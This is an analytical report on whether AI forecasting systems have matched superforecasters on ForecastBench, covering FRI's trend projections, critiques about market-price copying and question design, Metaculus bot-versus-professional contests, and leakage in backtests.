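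The January figures show the effect on a small scale. The best model score fell from 0.117 to 0.102 in a year, and the superforecasters were still 0.017 ahead. At 0.015 a year, closing that gap would take 13.6 months. In index points, the year's improvement was 2.27 and the remaining gap was 2.78, which would take 14.7 months to close at that rate. FRI had no strong evidence that progress was more linear on one measure than on the other, so there was no good reason to prefer either date.

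The projection had already moved further without any change of measure, from November 2026 in the January post to March 2027 in the March post, both on the adjusted Brier score. FRI did not explain this move. Scores change as questions resolve, and with only a few models on the trend line, modest changes can shift the date by months.

The 95% intervals cover only uncertainty about where the straight line lies. FRI says they do not account for progress speeding up or slowing down. Bastani and colleagues had raised the possibility of a slowdown in October, when they warned that the last part of the gap might be the hardest to close. Although each interval is about two years wide, the intervals therefore understate how uncertain the date of parity was.

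### What forecasters expected

On February 23, 2026, FRI published the fifth wave of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a recurring survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. The median superforecaster expected AI systems to beat the superforecaster score on ForecastBench by 2028, the median expert by 2030, and the median member of the public by 2033. All three dates were later than FRI's central projections.

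In its blog summary, FRI called superforecasters "the most bullish group" on automated forecasting. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects that this is misleading, because many respondents who expected an early AI win also thought it would mean little. They noted that the human forecasts came from a single exercise in 2024 and that many questions concerned weather, sports and financial data, where AI systems benefit from access to large amounts of data. One respondent pointed out that, with new systems entering every two weeks, some system would eventually beat the superforecasters by chance. Another thought the bar was high, because AI systems would have to learn when not to be confident and cope with many unusual kinds of question.

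Good Judgment is right that the blog post left this out, although FRI's full report included it. The objection is about what reaching the milestone would mean. It doesn't change the predicted dates, since someone can expect AI to win soon and still think the contest is a poor test.

### How the projections compare with July 2026

July 2026 falls within all four of FRI's overall intervals. It is four months before the central date in the October and January projections, and ten months before the May 2027 date in the most recent projection, which was the furthest off. The separate projection for dataset questions was very close, since FRI expected parity in June 2026 and reported it in May. Cowen's estimate of one to two years also looks much more accurate than Silver's estimate of 10 to 15.

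But FRI used a stricter standard in its projections than in its July report. The projected date is when the trend line reaches the superforecasters' score, while a system can be statistically indistinguishable from them and still score worse. The superforecasters were still first overall on July 6, so AI systems had not yet reached parity by the projections' standard, and the November 2026 estimate may have been more accurate than it appears. The survey also used a stricter milestone than the July report, asking respondents when AI systems would beat the superforecasters.

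The waiting period may make the leaderboard show an AI system's accuracy late. Dominus identifies Cassi's leading entry as Cassi-2026-05-10. If that is the date of its first forecasts, the 50-day wait ended on June 29, the same day an AI system first ranked above the superforecasters on market questions. In that case, the system was probably already that accurate in May, seven weeks before the leaderboard showed it.

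FRI based its October 2025 trend line on language models given simple prompts and no news, whereas Cassi's system searches for information and combines several models. Alexander estimates that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind specialized forecasting systems and will match top humans by the end of 2026. He gives no data for this estimate. If it is right, general-purpose models will reach parity close to November 2026, the date FRI first projected.

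## What the parity finding does and does not show

FRI's July finding is about scores on one benchmark. It supports the broader claim that AI systems forecast as well as superforecasters only if the 2024 median represents what superforecasters can do, scores on market questions reflect a system's own forecasting, and the benchmark's questions resemble those that people need answered. Critics dispute all three conditions. Metaculus contests offer a separate check, because people and AI systems answer the same new questions.

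### The 2024 median as a stand-in for superforecasters

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work, objects that FRI compares AI systems that keep improving with a human score from a single exercise in 2024. It also thinks the exercise was poor, with only about eight forecasters per question. A basic order from Good Judgment has at least 16, and includes structured ways of combining their forecasts, "red teams" to challenge the reasoning, and updates as news arrives. In July the company wrote that the participants in the 2024 exercise had worked "largely alone, with minimal updating".

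Karger and colleagues ended the exercise with a group stage, so the complaint about a lack of teamwork is only partly right. But the discussion was optional and lasted only a few days, so it may have captured only part of the benefit of teamwork. Good Judgment cites randomized trials in which teams consistently forecast better than individuals.

Superforecasters and AI systems both submit one forecast per question and never revise it, so the lack of updating affects them equally. ForecastBench therefore doesn't test how well either group responds to news after the due date. Superforecasters may be better at this, but an AI system can easily check the news on hundreds of questions every day.

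Better ways of combining the 2024 forecasts might have improved the superforecasters' score, but the choice between a median and a mean made little difference. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), a report on a forecasting system built at the investment firm Bridgewater, gives both results for the 2024 questions. The superforecasters' Brier score was 0.1110 with the median and 0.1123 with the mean.

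The age of the forecasts is a more serious problem. The Forecasting Research Institute warns that the extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable over time. Superforecasters may also have improved since then, partly because they can now use AI. A Metaculus review, *AI forecasting in 2026*, cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo made human forecasts 24 to 28% more accurate. The gain may be smaller for experts, but a superforecaster with current AI tools could well beat the 2024 median.

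In October 2025 a reader with the username aog commented on the post by Bastani and colleagues that comparing one language model with the median of a crowd was unfair to the model. The reader suggested comparing one model with one superforecaster, or a crowd of models with a crowd of superforecasters. This objection was strong when GPT-4.5 led the models with a single forecast per question. It is weaker now because xAI's entry averages eight forecasts and Cassi's combines several models. However, forecasts from copies of one model probably share more errors than forecasts from different people.

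An AI system that matches the 2024 superforecaster median would probably beat most of the 39 participants individually, but it might still lose to the kind of team whose forecasts Good Judgment sells.

### Market prices and copying

On market questions, a system can score well by repeating the price in its prompt. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with those prices. The model gave exactly the market price on 26 of 122 questions, and the median difference was half a percentage point. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn that claims of matching human performance can be circular, since a model that has seen human forecasts may copy them. Good Judgment complains that FRI's July post left open whether the leading systems do the same.

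In 2024, the best model overall would have scored better on the market questions in the human set if it had copied the market price. Alur and colleagues calculated that the price alone scored 0.0965 on these questions (lower is better), while the model, which had the price, scored 0.107. The superforecasters, who also had the price, scored 0.0740.

Dominus repeated this comparison in August 2026 for 527 entries, each with at least 50 resolved market questions. He found that 442 had done significantly worse than the market price, and none had done significantly better once he corrected for running so many tests. Before the correction, Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecaster median (p = 0.017) looked significantly better. But chance would produce about two such results among the roughly 90 entries that weren't clearly worse, even if none of them had any real advantage.

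Dominus argues that these two p-values need no correction, because FRI and Good Judgment had singled out Cassi and the superforecasters before he ran his tests. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, because FRI chose them as its standard before anyone had a score. It is less convincing for Cassi, because FRI named its system for its high market score, and the August test presumably includes many of the questions that produced that score.

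Dominus says the 442 entries did worse than the older price in their prompts, but he tested them against the price on the due date, which was slightly more accurate. Some of the 442 may therefore have just copied the price they were given. His comparison with the older price is less strict but leads to much the same conclusion. Copying that price would have earned a Brier Index of 70.9, and 204 of the 273 entries on the tournament leaderboard scored no higher.

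In FRI's own runs, plain language models forecast much better when they are given the market price. FRI gives its models the same questions with and without the price, and Dominus compared 30 such runs. The median Brier Index was 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, which is barely better than always forecasting 50%. These models had simple prompts and no news, so the result may not apply to systems that search for information.

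A forecast can be close to the market price without being copied from it. About half of the market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, where independent forecasters would often agree. An anonymous entry called red-lizard was within half a percentage point of the price on 67% of questions, which could reflect copying, agreement about near-certain events, or both. The data aren't enough to tell which, because outside teams do not publish their prompts.

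Copying is also a poor explanation for a system that beats the market. Submitting the due-date price gives an advantage of exactly zero, so if Cassi's advantage is real, its system must have added something to that price. The added information might still come from other markets. For example, a system could use a real-money price on Polymarket to correct a play-money price on Manifold. Nobody appears to have shown that Cassi does this. Correcting prices this way would be a useful skill, but it isn't the judgment about one-off events that makes market questions valuable to FRI.

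Good Judgment cites a Financial Times test as evidence that AI systems rely on markets. The newspaper compared an AI system with the market and superforecasters on Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions since November 2024, and the AI did about as well as the market. The rationale it generated for the April 2026 meeting described relying heavily on "market-based trackers". Good Judgment adds that superforecasters beat the market in September 2025 by putting the chance of a rate cut at 100% when the market was in the low 90s. One such success is weak evidence of better judgment. Once the cut happened, a 93% forecast had a Brier score of 0.005, where 0 is perfect, and someone who always rounded up to certainty would have matched the superforecasters that month.

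### What the questions leave out

ForecastBench uses only yes/no questions. Good Judgment says most of its clients instead need probabilities for several outcomes or a range of values, along with the reasoning.

Half of the questions also come from templates. One from September 2025 asked whether Summer McIntosh would still hold the world record in the 400-meter individual medley a month later. Good Judgment notes that nobody would have hired superforecasters to predict a city's temperature next month, because weather models already do that. Developers now know the templates and data sources and can build systems around them, whereas the superforecasters in 2024 were new to the questions. A system that has learned how often swimming records are broken has a real but narrow skill.

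Good Judgment makes the same criticism of some market questions, which it calls "dataset questions in market clothing". Its examples in July were whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. The temperature question depends mostly on data, but the football question also depends on injuries and team selection. A database can also settle questions that are hard to predict, such as who will win an election.

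Questions about policy and economics are a better test of AI systems. Alur and colleagues collected 322 questions from a prediction market on politics, economics and technology, leaving out sports, weather and thinly traded markets. Their system forecast each question as of five dates, making 1,610 forecasts in all. It scored 0.1258, worse than the market's 0.1106. On ForecastBench's market questions, the same system had scored 0.0753, better than the market's 0.0965. The reversal suggests that success on ForecastBench may not carry over to questions that matter more to decision-makers, although heavier trading probably made these prices harder to beat. Combining the system's forecasts with the market's gave better results than either alone, so the system still added information.

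Long-range forecasting remains mostly untested. The three-year forecasts from the first round do not resolve until July 2027, so the parity finding is based on forecasts of events no more than about two years ahead, and most of the resolved questions had much shorter horizons.

The benchmark also has no conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. Policymakers can use such questions to compare options, for example by looking at the likely crime rate with and without a cut in police funding. According to Alexander, FRI tested AI systems on them about a year before his November 2026 post and found that the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The experts he spoke to thought AI systems were still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, and they expected results from a new experiment within a few months.

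The question pairs in the 2024 round came closest to testing this skill, since the probability of event A given event B is the probability of both divided by the probability of B. Models did especially badly on them. Karger and colleagues reported a Brier score of 0.130 for the best model, GPT-4o, and 0.076 for the superforecasters, even though the superforecasters' score was calculated as if the two events were independent. FRI did not list pairs among the question types when it described the relaunched benchmark in October 2025.

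Even an accurate conditional forecast may not tell a decision-maker what a policy would cause. Alexander gives the example of an opposition party that wins because the economy is already bad. A bad economy is therefore more likely if that party wins, even if its policies do no harm. FRI is studying such cases with Freeciv, a strategy game that researchers can replay from the same point with only one thing changed.

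The Forecasting Research Institute's planned changes would address some of these limits. Quantile questions would require systems to estimate, for instance, the 95th percentile of the change in Apple's share price over seven days, which would show whether they express the right amount of uncertainty. Updated dataset questions may reduce the advantage of designing systems around known question templates. The changes the institute listed in July do not include conditional questions.

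Accuracy may also not be the main obstacle to using forecasts. De Neufville (2026) argues in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a single probability is of little use to decision-makers, who also need to know why an event is likely and what would make it less so. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, expects AI to help because it can answer many follow-up questions quickly. ForecastBench doesn't measure how good those answers are.

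### Professionals and bots on the same new questions

Metaculus's FutureEval contests compare professional forecasters and bots directly, so they need no old human scores and no adjustment for different questions. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) analyzes the spring 2026 contest, in which ten professionals and the bots answered 99 of the same questions. Metaculus chose the professionals for their records on its site. They had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots forecast in the last hour and a half, without access to the professionals' answers. Of the 99 questions, 63 were yes/no, 27 were numerical and 9 were multiple-choice.

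Metaculus combined each side's forecasts into a team forecast. It picked the ten bots by their scores on other questions in the contest, so a bot couldn't get onto the team through luck on the 99 questions. On a yes/no question, the bot team's score is 100 × ln(*b*/*h*), where *b* and *h* are the probabilities that the bot team and the human team gave to what happened. A negative score means the humans did better.

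| Contest | Bot team's average score | Significant human lead? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

If the professionals gave 70% to the outcome that occurred, the bots would score −20.0 by giving it 57% and −0.26 by giving it 69.8%.

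Wilson reports a p-value of 0.935 for the summer result. Together with the tiny gap, this implies a margin of error of roughly six points in either direction, so either the professionals or the bots could still be several points better. The evidence that the gap has shrunk is much stronger, because the 95% interval for spring 2026 (−4.87 to 2.37) is entirely above the interval for the second quarter of 2025 (−28.63 to −11.41).

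These contests are good independent support for FRI's finding, because Metaculus used different people, different questions and a different scoring rule. They also weaken one of Good Judgment's arguments. In July, the company cited Metaculus's report that professionals led the bots "by a large margin" in every quarterly contest, but the margin was small in the spring and summer contests, which Metaculus reported on in September and December.

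The best individual forecasters are still human. In the spring, nine of the ten professionals ranked above every bot, and in the summer four did. Most of the professionals lost their clear lead within one season, although luck strongly affects individual rankings based on about a hundred questions. The questions resolve within months, so FutureEval is no better than ForecastBench as a test of long-range forecasting.

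Bots have done even better in the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament, where they held five of the top ten places in August 2026, including first. De Neufville considers such results closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head contests. The rankings call for caution partly because bots can answer nearly every question, while most people answer only some. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, one of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd of 1,130 in the spring cup, but also 33rd of the 54 participants who answered more than three quarters of the questions.

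### Tests on questions that have already resolved

Alur and colleagues reported parity in November 2025, eight months before FRI did. In their system, several AI agents search the news and forecast separately. Another agent then identifies where they disagree and searches further to settle those points. A final statistical step pushes the forecast away from 50%, because the researchers found that language models hedge too much. On the 2024 human question set, the system scored 0.1076 and the superforecasters 0.1110.

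Both sides answered the same questions, so this comparison avoids the extrapolation in FRI's. But the researchers ran their system after many of the answers were known, and relied on search tools to hide everything published after the forecast date. Such tools often fail to do this. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" and restricted the results to dates before 2020, they got pages about American politics, even though the date became strongly associated with politics only after the events of January 6, 2021.

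Alur and colleagues estimated that 1.65% of their search results contained later information. But a system reads many results for each question. If it read 20 and leaks were independent, about 28% of questions would have at least one leak. The real share is probably lower because leaks tend to cluster. Many leaks also would not give away the answer. The researchers concluded that their findings held after tests that included removing every suspicious result.

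Seven leaked answers could account for the system's whole lead, although hiding a large deficit would take many more. The lead averages 0.0034 per forecast, or about 1.7 Brier points across 498 forecasts, and changing a 50% forecast to a correct 0% or 100% lowers the total by 0.25.

The test also produced some evidence against copying. Without market prices or access to the main prediction-market sites, the system scored 0.085 on the market questions, better than the market price's 0.096. Leaks could also have contributed to this result.

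*AI forecasting in 2026* judges this the most careful of the parity claims based on resolved questions, but considers none of them conclusive. In August 2025, Alur and colleagues also ran their system on 64 live markets, where answers could not leak. The test included no superforecasters, and the sample was too small to distinguish the system's score of 0.1002 from the market's.
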